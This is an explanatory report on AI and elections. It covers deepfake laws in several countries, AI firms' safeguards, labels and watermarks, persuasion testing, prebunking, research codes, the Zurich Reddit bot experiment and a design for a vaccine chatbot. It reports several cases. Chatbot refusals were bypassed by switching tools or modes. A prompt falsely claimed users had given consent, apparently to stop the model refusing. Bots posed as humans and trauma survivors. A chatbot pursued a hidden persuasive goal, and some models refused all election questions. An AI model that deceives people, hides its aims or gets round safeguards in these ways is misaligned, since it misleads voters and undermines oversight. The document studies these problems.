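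The objection is convincing against laws that make officials guess how a video will affect voters. It is much weaker against a narrower ban on lies about how, when or where to vote, which Mendez suggested. Such a ban would cover the fake Biden call. Hawaii already bans false reports that a candidate has withdrawn, which was the lie in the fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly in Ireland. The objection is also weaker against bans on sexual deepfakes, because these harm the person shown even if nobody believes them.

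Narrow laws like these would not have helped Talarico. He could sue for defamation, but he would first have to find the people who made the video, and any judgment would come long after the election. Because the law strongly protects political speech, a candidate in his position depends mostly on journalists and platforms' own rules.

### South Korea and Denmark

South Korea's rule is much stricter. Since January 2024 it has banned realistic AI-made images, sound and video in election campaigning for the 90 days before a vote, with penalties of up to seven years in prison. Labeling the material as AI-made doesn't exempt it during that period, though it does earlier in the campaign. The ban also covers fakes that candidates make of themselves. In the 2022 presidential race, Yoon Suk Yeol's campaign used an AI double of him to answer voters' questions, which would now be illegal in the last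 90 days.

This rule is easy to apply because officials don't have to judge whether a fake is harmful or whether voters recognized it as satire. But it also bans harmless and useful material, such as a candidate's speech translated into another language and spoken in a clone of their own voice. An American court would almost certainly strike it down.

In 2025, Denmark's government instead proposed changing copyright law to give people a right over their own face, body and voice. They could demand the removal of realistic imitations published without their consent, and seek compensation. The right would protect everyone, not just politicians, all year round. The proposal exempts satire and parody and doesn't include prison sentences.

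The Danish approach relies on the person imitated to object, so officials don't have to judge what is true in politics. But victims have to find the fakes and act on them, and the right doesn't help when a fake shows an invented person. In the Talarico case, the former pupil whose identity was stolen would have had a better claim than Talarico.

### An undisclosed campaign chatbot

Suppose a political party uses a chatbot to text with voters about their concerns. The chatbot introduces itself as Anna, a local volunteer, but everything it says about the party's policies is true.

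In the EU, Anna is illegal because she doesn't say she is AI. The fine can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The company that supplied the chatbot is responsible, or the party if it built Anna. The messages probably also count as political advertising. If so, they need a label, and the party needs people's consent to use their personal data to choose who receives them. From December 2027, Anna will also be a high-risk system. The ban on harmful manipulation probably won't apply, because it would be hard to show that true statements about policy caused anyone significant harm.

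Anna is probably legal in most American states. State deepfake laws cover fake recordings or pictures, usually of real people, and she is neither a recording nor a picture. If the party used an AI voice to call voters as Anna, it would generally need their consent.

California is an exception. Since 2019 it has banned passing off bots as human online in order to deceive people and influence their vote. Even there, Anna might not break the law, because her statements about policy are true. The law covers public websites and apps, so it may not apply to text messages.

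### A satirical deepfake

Suppose that ten days before an election, a comedian posts a realistic fake video of a mayoral candidate promising to replace the city's buses with donkeys.

In the EU, the video is legal with a discreet label, and the AI Act doesn't require the label if the comedian made the video purely as a hobby. The candidate could still sue under national defamation law but would struggle to show that anyone took the video seriously.

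The appeals court held that a video labelled as parody isn't a deepfake under Minnesota's law, because a reasonable person wouldn't take it as real. But a rival politician who reposts the video without the label may be committing a crime if they intend to affect the election and know or should know that the video is fake. Franson was in roughly that situation. The donkeys might make the joke obvious without a label, but she couldn't be sure of that in advance.

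Montana's anti-deepfakes law explicitly exempts satire, but a comedian might wait months for confirmation that the exemption applies, and might decide not to publish the joke at all. The committee that won there had sent voters mailers showing legislators with AI-made pride flags and oversized pronoun badges. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) reports that three complaints against the committee stayed open until the day before a court hearing, when the state's election regulator concluded that the pictures were satire. The institute represents the committee and has an interest in presenting the delay as unfair, but Ibrahim (2026), in *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*, gives the same sequence of events.

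In South Korea, by contrast, the comedian could go to prison if a court treated the video as campaigning, with or without a label.

### Enforcement so far

The best-known American penalty for an election deepfake is the $6 million fine the FCC imposed on Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the fake Biden calls. The FCC fined him for disguising the number the calls came from, not under a law about AI. A phone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

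The FTC began enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act by sending warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, according to Newsroom America. In the EU, authorities have been able to enforce the AI Act's disclosure duties for only four months, and the nudification ban for only a few days. South Korea moved faster, and in less than three weeks in early 2024 its election commission found 129 deepfakes that broke the new rules. That count doesn't show how many people saw the deepfakes or whether the ban deterred others.

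Foreign operations are the hardest to punish. Texas could charge whoever made the Talarico video, but if researchers are right that a Russia-linked group was behind it, an arrest is very unlikely.

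## How well do the safeguards of AI companies and platforms work?

Most safeguards stop some casual misuse of a company's own product, as X's restrictions on Grok did, but a determined group can usually get around them. Safeguards can also burden people who were doing nothing wrong, which is the main objection to some of them.

### Refusals

AI companies train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and many also run separate filters on requests and answers. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how well these safeguards work against election falsehoods between February and August 2026.

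Researchers wrote questions based on the profiles and posts of people who deny election results, and put them to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. None endorsed a false claim, even when pressed. But while explaining why nobody could rig an election by bribing one election worker, Claude wrongly said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. No state requires their presence. De la Fuente and colleagues had similar results with six models. No model affirmed more than 4% of misleading claims, though Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedged answers to 22% of them and Gemini to 18%.

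Many of these rumours are years old and well debunked, so the results are weak evidence about new ones, such as the accusation against James Talarico that Gemini repeated.

The chatbots did much worse with images. Every tool the Brennan Center tested made convincing fakes, such as a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, or a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, most got it wrong, even about images they had generated themselves.

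Visual disinformation is hard to prevent partly because a picture can be harmless until someone captions it. A model can contradict a false statement if its training data contain the facts. But a newspaper might want a picture of someone at a drop box for an article about postal voting, and the same picture becomes disinformation when someone posts it as proof of fraud. The fake memo is a clearer case because few people have an honest use for one.

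Some refusals were easy to get around by switching to another tool or mode. Runway, an image and video generator, replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail, and Gemini put the ballots back on request. ChatGPT's slower mode refused to remove a "fictional" watermark from a fake Homeland Security memo, but its fast mode removed it.

The center repeated its image tests in October. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only OpenAI had made real improvements. ChatGPT now answered requests about election fraud with cartoons. Cartoons are a good compromise because they can illustrate an article but can't pass as evidence. Gemini had stopped adding a visible watermark, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

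It is hard to tell whether refusals have improved over a longer period. In 2024 CCDH's *Fake Image Factories* reported that popular image generators produced election disinformation in 41% of cases, but the Brennan Center's main finding is that every tool made fakes, which can't be compared with that rate. Counts of refusals are also hard to interpret. OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates in the month before the 2024 US election, but nobody knows how many of those users got their pictures elsewhere.

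Refusing too many questions also does harm. Bode and Groome note that some models refused to answer any election questions, which leaves voters without answers that would usually have been right.

### Account bans and threat reports

A company that runs its own model can see what users type, what the model writes back, and account details such as login times. Investigators can link accounts that behave alike and search the web for text the model wrote, which is how OpenAI matched Rybar's prompt to posts on X. They can't see what the same people wrote without the company's model. Monitoring also intrudes on privacy, because investigators looking for propagandists have to examine other users' conversations too.

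A ban can come late. The invented Iranian journalists had been getting articles published for about 15 months when OpenAI announced that it had stopped the operation. Publicity may have done more damage to the operation than the ban, because an operator can open a new account in minutes but needs months to replace a fake journalist with a long list of published articles. Editors who read the threat report can also check their archives for the fake journalists' names.

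Banned users can switch to other models, as the operators of the campaign against Sanae Takaichi probably did after ChatGPT refused to help. They may have to use a weaker model, but translating comments or writing a pitch to an editor doesn't require the best one. Bans should therefore work best against operations that depend on a company's newest capabilities.

Companies could make it easier to judge how well their bans work by publishing how long each operation had used their product before they found it, and how many banned users came back.

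### Labels, watermarks and provenance data

A label is a notice that people can see. A watermark is a hidden pattern in an image, recording or text that software can detect. Provenance data are a record attached to a file, usually with a digital signature that reveals tampering. Since August 2026, laws in the EU and California have required many companies to take some of these measures.

Labels, provenance data and watermarks all have weaknesses. Anyone can crop out a label, and a screenshot doesn't keep the provenance data. A good watermark can survive a screenshot, but someone who runs an open-weight model can often turn watermarking off. Reading a watermark also usually requires a detector from the company that created it.

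For Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, reporters and the human rights group WITNESS looked for tools that detect AI-generated content at 13 companies. Seven did not seem to have a public one. Of the other six companies, only one had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator. A journalist with a suspicious picture would have to try several detectors, and the picture could still be fake if none of them flagged it. Chatbots could check for people, but most don't look for the digital labels that mark images as AI-generated, according to Ahmed's *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026).

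Social networks often fail to tell users that an image or video was made with AI. In an audit published in 2025, reporters posted 516 AI-made images and videos on large platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with provenance data to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave any warning, and viewers had to open the video's description to find it.

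These losses multiply. If a generator marks 80% of its images, platforms label half of those, and half of viewers notice the label, the warning is noticed in only one viewing in five. Some viewers who see no label may assume the picture is real.

Even when people notice a label, it may not change what they think. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed AI-written policy arguments to 1,601 Americans. The arguments moved opinions by nearly 10 points, whether or not a label said AI had written them. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (2025), Spearing, Gile and colleagues tested a biased AI-written article. According to the science news service Scimex, a disclaimer had no impact. Discrediting AI beforehand made people more sceptical of AI in general,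 but did not seem to reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article afterwards did help.

Labels seem to work better on images and videos than on written arguments. This makes sense because a recording is evidence only if the event happened, whereas the strength of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues found in *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025) that every label they tested reduced belief in a post's claim, though labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post. But in a 2026 study by Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing still affected people's judgment after a warning that it was fake, even among those who believed the warning.

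### Testing persuasion before release

AI companies test new models for severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, but have disagreed about whether to count persuasion among them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's tests, originally included persuasion. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium, just above the threshold between low and medium. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the persuasion category and said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

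In September 2025, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework, to cover models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm. In its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them, saying it didn't yet understand the capability well enough. Anthropic addresses these risks mainly through its usage policy, which forbids deceptive interference in elections and the targeting of voters.

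Some evidence supports OpenAI's approach, because the harm depends heavily on how many people a campaign reaches, which a laboratory test can't measure. But usage rules are almost impossible to enforce once a company has released a model's files, as OpenAI has done with some models. A test before release would be most useful for models released this way.

Google DeepMind's approach could miss persuasion that doesn't look manipulative. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, a chatbot with a hidden goal changed views on public policy about as much as one told to manipulate, but a test that counted manipulative cues would rate the hidden-goal chatbot as much safer.

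Schroeder and colleagues want a standard persuasion test for every leading model, with the scores published before release. That would let outsiders compare companies, but it would also show campaigns which model to choose. An open-weight model's score might also soon become inaccurate, since users can train the model to be more persuasive.

### Comparing chatbots with informed discussion

A persuasion score measures how much a model changes people's opinions, but some of those changes are improvements. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging a model's influence against deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and then answers the survey again. People with opposing politics can accept this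 as a fair way to change minds without agreeing on what the result should be.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, on subjects such as taxes, fossil fuels, voting systems and chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed one of the policy topics, and the rest talked about travel. If deliberation had raised support for ranked-choice voting and lowered support for a tax, for example, a model would do well if its conversations tended to do the same.

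On average, the models did. The association was statistically significant for the political questions and questions about chatbots, but there was no sign of it among people who talked about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less enjoyable and less compelling than most of the others.

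However, the chatbots left polarisation almost unchanged, while the deliberative polls had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale. Hewitt and colleagues suggest flattery as one explanation, since a chatbot may agree with a user where a political opponent would argue, but they did not test this.

A chatbot could also pass the benchmark by using false claims, if they moved people in the same directions as deliberation. A chatbot's owner who tilted its answers about one law could hide the tilt among 65 proposals, so large differences on single questions deserve investigation, especially where they benefit the company. Hewitt and colleagues do not want companies to train models to match the polls, because a model might sometimes inform people better than a poll did. Polls also go out of date, and they left out immigration because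 the relevant facts had changed since the last poll.

The experiment did not instruct the models to persuade, so it is better evidence about ordinary use than about what a campaign could do with the same models.

### Detecting fake crowds

A swarm's accounts would not behave alike in the ways that usually expose fake networks. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want platforms to search continuously for subtler signs, such as many accounts changing their position at the same moment, and to test their detectors on simulated swarms before each election. They also propose optional software on people's own devices that would mark suspicious posts. Nobody has shown that these measures would catch a real swarm, and testing on simulated swarms helps only if real ones behave like them.

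As with the screening of visa holders, even a fairly accurate detector would flag many of the wrong people. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts and 100,000 of them belong to a swarm. If the detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 0.5% of the real accounts, it will flag 90,000 fakes and about 500,000 real accounts. Members of genuine movements would be especially likely to be flagged, because they often agree to post the same slogan on the same day. A platform could use such a detector to choose accounts for a closer look, but shouldn't delete accounts on that basis alone.

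An outside body could check the platforms' work. Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, backed by the United Nations, that would combine anonymised data from platforms with reports from independent researchers. It would rate each incident by the strength of the evidence and the likely harm, and keep a public database. The public would then depend less on companies that choose which cases to reveal. But UN member states would hold rotating seats on the board, and some of those states run influence operations. The observatory would also need platforms to hand over data.

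Cooperation of this kind has shrunk in the United States. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center says that the federal government has withdrawn its support for sharing threat information with election officials, and that many officials no longer trust it.

### Proof of personhood

A platform could ask each user to prove that they are a person, rather than hunt for fake accounts. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues describe a version that protects privacy in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is real and gives them one digital credential. When that person joins a website, their phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. The website can tell if the same credential has already opened an account there, but it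 can't link that account to the person's accounts on other sites.

This would make a swarm more expensive. Someone who wanted 500 fake neighbours would have to steal 500 credentials or buy them from real people. If people charged $20 each, the total would be $10,000, which would deter a prankster but not a government. A credential also can't prove who wrote a post, since its owner could let an AI agent use the account. Schroeder and colleagues point out that criminals can hijack verified accounts, and that millions of people have no formal identity documents.

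The privacy risk of identity checks depends on their design. A platform that collects copies of passports will have a list linking every pseudonym to a name, which hackers could steal or a government could demand. In 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. Four years later, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users from one internet company. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement in 2012, finding no clear sign that it had reduced illegal posts.

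Good cryptography can prevent such a list from existing, but a dissident would have to trust that the issuer built the system as promised. Iris scans would help people without documents, but an iris can't be replaced if the scan leaks. A nurse who wants to complain anonymously about her hospital might decide not to risk it, even if the system is safe. Proof of personhood therefore seems better suited to petitions and public consultations, where officials need to count separate people, than to everyday discussion.

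### Using AI against falsehoods

AI can also help people resist false claims. Pre-bunking means showing people a weakened version of a false claim, with a rebuttal, before they encounter the claim itself. An expert used to have to write a new message for each rumour.

In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) tested whether an LLM could write messages that inoculate readers against misinformation. Before the 2024 election, 4,293 registered American voters read a persuasive article promoting one of five election myths. Some participants first read an AI-written rebuttal of that myth, while the control group read an AI-written article about returning to the office. The researchers, from Caltech, Washington University in St. Louis and Cambridge, have since published the study in *Royal Society Open Science*.

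In the control group, average belief in the myth rose from 4.89 to 5.32 on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people who had read the rebuttal, it fell from 4.85 to 4.78. On average, the rebuttal mainly kept belief in the myth from rising and did little to reduce existing belief. The effect was smaller but still detectable a week later, and it was similar for Democrats and Republicans. Rebuttals that people had reviewed worked no better than unreviewed ones.

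Trust in elections was harder to protect. Confidence in the national vote count fell by 0.37 points in the control group and by 0.17 among people who read the rebuttal. In the 2024 version of the paper, that difference was no longer significant a week later, although Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* gives the impression that it lasted.

A second experiment, reported in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026), compared articles with chatbots among 5,432 voters recruited in the last days before the 2024 election. Both formats reduced belief in rumours, and the reduction lasted past the election. The article did about as well as the chatbot, whereas conversation clearly outperformed written messages in the political persuasion experiments. Only a tenth of the participants were assigned the article, so the test could have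 missed a small difference. If the result holds, election offices could publish an article instead of running a chatbot.

People still have to read that page, and the participants in these experiments had agreed to take part. Platforms could help reach other people. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested three short videos from a campaign that reached more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. In surveys of 19,735 people, the videos made viewers better at recognising tactics such as scapegoating. Some of the researchers worked for Google, which owns YouTube.

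Schroeder and colleagues also suggest using AI agents to reply to manipulation on social networks. The agents would reply only where a platform had detected manipulation, and their replies would be watermarked and supervised by humans. Without those limits, the replies could drown out real people as much as a swarm would.

Any automatic rebuttal is only as reliable as the facts its operator supplies. Linegar and colleagues gave their model guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Norden says the government has since cut back its work on accurate election information, and that the administration now spreads falsehoods about elections itself. The experiments tested only false rumours, so we can't assume pre-bunking would fail against a true one. A government that expected an honest report of fraud could use the same method to discredit it in advance, which is a good reason to leave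 pre-bunking to independent election offices and news organisations.

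## What must researchers, campaigns and public bodies do when they use AI?

Most everyday uses of AI break no law, so researchers, officials and campaign staff rely on professional guidance to judge what is acceptable. Each of the main codes includes most of these four duties: people must take responsibility for the result, disclose that they used AI, check what it produced, and give it as little personal data as possible. The codes are much vaguer about how much checking is enough, and most have no way to make people comply.

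### Four codes

The European Commission's non-binding *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (third version, 2026) hold researchers accountable for everything they produce with AI and say that an AI system can't be an author. Researchers should disclose "substantial" use, such as having AI review literature or interpret data, but don't need to disclose basic help with editing. They should check that each cited paper exists and that the AI has summarised it correctly. They should also keep other people's personal data out of external AI tools unless they have consent or another legal basis.

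Teams that write systematic reviews have stricter guidance, called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). In *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) explain that Cochrane and three similar organisations expect authors to report any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study qualifies, and to show that the tool works well enough for their particular review. According to *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a summary of the April 2026 version by the software company Nested Knowledge, RAISE rejects using LLMs to combine results across studies but accepts using them to produce plain-language versions of syntheses that people have written.

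The British government's *AI Playbook* (2025) sets out ten principles for public bodies, including human control at the right stages. Nobody can approve each reply from a live chatbot before it goes out, so officials must test the chatbot fully before launch and check it regularly afterwards. They should also make it clear when the public is dealing with AI. Under a separate transparency standard, central departments must publish a record of certain tools, including who is responsible for each one.

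Campaigns have the least guidance. Before the 2024 European elections, the European party alliances signed a voluntary code drafted by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. They promised not to spread deceptive fakes of candidates or officials, and to label AI-generated content. The code covered only that election and dealt mainly with what parties publish, so it is little help to a campaign deciding what its chatbot may ask voters or how long to keep their answers.

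Even the detailed codes leave a lot to judgement. Researchers should disclose that an LLM suggested an argument but needn't disclose that it tidied a clumsy paragraph, and a single chat often involves both. Flemyng and Lenkewitz also acknowledge in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* that there is no agreed error rate at which a tool becomes unfit for use.

The research codes also deal mostly with researchers' duties to their readers. For example, a team that publishes every prompt it used may still have deceived the people it studied.

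### The Zurich experiment

Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million users, post opinions for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted replies written by LLMs, using accounts that seemed to belong to people. They started with 34 accounts, but 21 were soon hidden from other users, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas.

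For each opinion, the system wrote 16 possible replies, and an LLM judge picked the best one. In one version of the experiment, another LLM first read the user's posting history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions for this step, which falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent". The researchers may have added this claim to keep the model from refusing.

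The forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*) found accounts that claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026, *How Far Did They Go?*) analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma. They used an LLM to label the comments and checked 100 of its identity labels by hand.

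The university's ethics committee had reviewed a plan to use arguments based on people's values. It called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers used undisclosed AI on the forum even though the forum banned it. They also switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee.

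The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning but argued that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. On 26 April the moderators told the forum's members. Reddit then banned the remaining accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

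### Was the deception necessary?

The researchers argued that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so asking for consent would have ruined the experiment. They had chosen a forum where people ask to be challenged, and had read every comment they posted to make sure it was harmless. Their accounts posted only 10 to 15 of the forum's roughly 7,000 daily comments. Their concern about realism was reasonable, because most evidence on persuasive chatbots comes from paid volunteers, while propagandists target people without their consent.

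Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University argued that it had harmed the forum because members could no longer trust that they were talking to people. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) adds that the experiment's accounts misrepresented the marginalised groups they impersonated.

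The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on its members. This only partly answers the Zurich team, because old posts can't show whether a live user would change their mind. But other studies have obtained consent while withholding some details from participants. In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people who agreed to take part without knowing whether their partner would be a human or an AI. *The Hidden Puppet Master* concealed the chatbot's aim during the conversation and revealed it in a full debriefing. The Zurich team could have asked the moderators to approve a study that members knew about in outline. The moderators say they would have refused the actual experiment, but that was a reason to look for another forum.

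The false identities also weakened the science. In their draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. But if a supposed rape survivor's story changed someone's mind, the experiment measured the effect of invented testimony as well as of argument. Profiling users made the comments barely more persuasive. In the threads the researchers analysed, personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time and generic ones 17%.

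The experiment included human review, as the codes recommend. The reviewers checked each comment for harm, but evidently did not count a false claim to have survived rape as harmful.

### A chatbot for hesitant parents

Suppose a health agency wants a chatbot to explain the evidence on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to parents who are unsure about it.

A public health agency should first ask whether it needs a chatbot. In *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging* (2025), Neil Sehgal and colleagues studied 930 vaccine-hesitant parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Some talked with a chatbot about the HPV vaccine, some read official material and some got no message. Compared with no message, the chatbots raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point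 scale. They did no better than the official material, and the official material's effect lasted longer.

An experiment in which a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories is more encouraging, but *Science* has flagged the paper over discrepancies in its analysis. The researchers' reanalysis gives similar results, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The best argument for the vaccine chatbot is probably that it could answer questions a leaflet leaves out, at any hour and in more languages. The agency should launch it as a trial that compares it with a good leaflet.

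When a chatbot answers parents' questions about the MMR vaccine, experts should write the answers from systematic reviews, and the LLM should only match questions to those answers and put them into plain words. If a parent asks about seizures, the chatbot should give the 2021 Cochrane review's estimate of one extra fever-related seizure for every 1,150 to 1,700 doses. It can add that these seizures rarely do lasting harm, and that two doses prevent about 96% of measles cases. If a parent asks whether a child with an immune disorder can have the vaccine, the chatbot should show a fixed message sending the parent to a doctor rather than decide itself.

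A public agency's chatbot for parents with questions about vaccination needs the child's age, because the vaccination schedule depends on it. Beyond that, it should use only what the parent chooses to type. It doesn't need the parent's name, medical records or social media posts, and it shouldn't guess her religion or politics from how she writes. The agency would lose little, since personal data adds little to a chatbot's persuasiveness. The agency's contract should forbid the AI company from training models on the conversations. The agency should delete the conversations after a few weeks, even if it has removed the names, and never pass them to the child's school.

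The opening message should tell parents that they are talking to an AI system, that the agency runs it and recommends the vaccine, what happens to their messages, and how to reach a nurse. Each answer should link to its source and show when an expert last checked it, because answers can become outdated. Soon after the World Health Organization launched its chatbot SARAH in 2024, Bloomberg reported that it had described an Alzheimer's drug as still in trials, though American regulators had already approved it.

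### Checking it and switching it off

Before launch, testers should ask the chatbot several hundred questions in every language it offers, including questions about current rumours. When the chatbot has no approved answer, it should tell the user that and not search the web, where the rumour may be the only information available.

If testers find no dangerous errors in 500 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 600 in 100,000. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 answers without a dangerous error, and few agencies could have experts read that many. Fixed text is safer wherever a mistake could hurt a child, such as in advice on a severe allergic reaction. Nurses should also read a random sample of live conversations every week.

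Flemyng and Lenkewitz describe three possible decisions about an AI tool: proceed, proceed with mitigations, or do not proceed. The agency should make that decision again after launch, using rules it wrote beforehand. A named official should have the power to switch the chatbot off without asking the team that built it. If the chatbot gives even one dangerous answer, the agency should take it offline the same day. If it does clearly worse in one language, the agency should withdraw that language. If regulators announce a new safety concern, the agency should withdraw the affected answers until experts have reviewed them. The agency should close the chatbot if, after six months, parents who used it understand the evidence no better than those who read the leaflet, and it hasn't reached parents whom the leaflet missed.

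### Where explaining becomes manipulation

The agency wants parents to vaccinate and is free to argue for it openly. The chatbot becomes manipulative when it relies on something the parent would object to if she noticed it. Here are five ways it could answer the mother who asked about seizures:

| The chatbot's reply | What it is |
|---|---|
| Gives the risks of the vaccine and of measles, with sources | Explanation |
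| Adds that the agency recommends the vaccine, and why | Persuasion |
| Describes the dangers of measles and leaves out the seizure figure | Manipulation, because it hides what she asked for |
| Claims to be a mother who once had the same worry | Manipulation, because the experience is invented |
| Notices that she feels guilty and tells her good parents don't wait | Manipulation, because it works on her guilt and gives no reason |

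True figures can mislead too. Measles causes brain inflammation in about 1 in 1,000 cases, and the vaccine does so after at most about 1 in a million doses. If the chatbot wrote that measles is therefore 1,000 times as dangerous in this respect, it would be comparing a vaccinated child with one who already has measles. The mother needs to compare a vaccinated child with an unvaccinated one. If 1 in 100 unvaccinated children in the area would catch measles, an unvaccinated child's risk of brain inflammation from it is 1 in 100,000, or ten times the vaccine's. That is still a good reason to vaccinate. The chatbot should add that the local risk is low largely because other parents have vaccinated their children.

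Instructing a model to be accurate helps prevent falsehoods. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which models told to argue for a conspiracy theory became much less persuasive when they also had to be truthful. But a model can follow such an instruction and still mislead people through its choice of true facts.

A chatbot can also become manipulative without anyone intending it. If the agency has software choose the replies that produce the most vaccination bookings, the software will select whatever works, including replies that make parents feel guilty or leave out relevant facts. The Zurich system chose its replies in a similar way. A better test would be whether parents can correctly describe the benefits and risks afterwards, with a well-informed refusal also counted as a success.

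In Google DeepMind's experiments on public policy, telling a chatbot to manipulate people produced no clear gain. That weakens the argument, which some people would accept, that a health agency may use a little manipulation to save children from measles. Parents who discovered the manipulation might also distrust the agency about the next vaccine.

### Do people follow voluntary guidance?

The best evidence on disclosure policies comes from scientific publishing, and it is discouraging. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (2025), Yongyuan He and Yi Bu examined 5,114 journals, about 70% of which had a policy on AI, usually requiring disclosure. Signs of AI writing increased about as much in journals with a policy as in those without one. The researchers also searched the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only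 76, or 0.1%, disclosed using AI. Some of the other papers may have used AI only for editing, which many policies exempt, but that is unlikely to explain such a low figure.

The American Association for Cancer Research ran detection software on submissions to its journals and found probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024. The association required authors to disclose their use of AI, but fewer than a quarter did. After it banned AI in peer review in late 2023, the amount of AI text in reviews fell by half, then more than doubled within months.

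Researchers have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. In its guidelines, the European Commission notes that readers may rate a text lower if its author discloses help from AI, and asks institutions to protect people who disclose it. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that disclosing the use of AI reduced people's trust in the user, but being exposed by someone else reduced it more. Disclosure therefore preserves more trust than silence only if exposure is fairly likely, which it currently isn't.

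Public bodies and campaigns have done little better. The British transparency standard became mandatory for central departments in 2024, but a parliamentary committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. AI Forensics, a European research group, found 51 uses of AI-generated images in French parties' campaigns for the 2024 elections, none of them labelled. The party alliances' code called for labels, but the national parties had not signed it.

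Guidance seems more likely to work when someone can block work that ignores it. Cochrane can reject a review that doesn't report its use of AI, whereas the Zurich committee could only give advice. Much online research may never reach an ethics committee. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study in which only 13.9% of papers using Reddit data mentioned ethics review. Many of those projects only read public posts and may not have needed approval, but a project that posts to a forum should need it.

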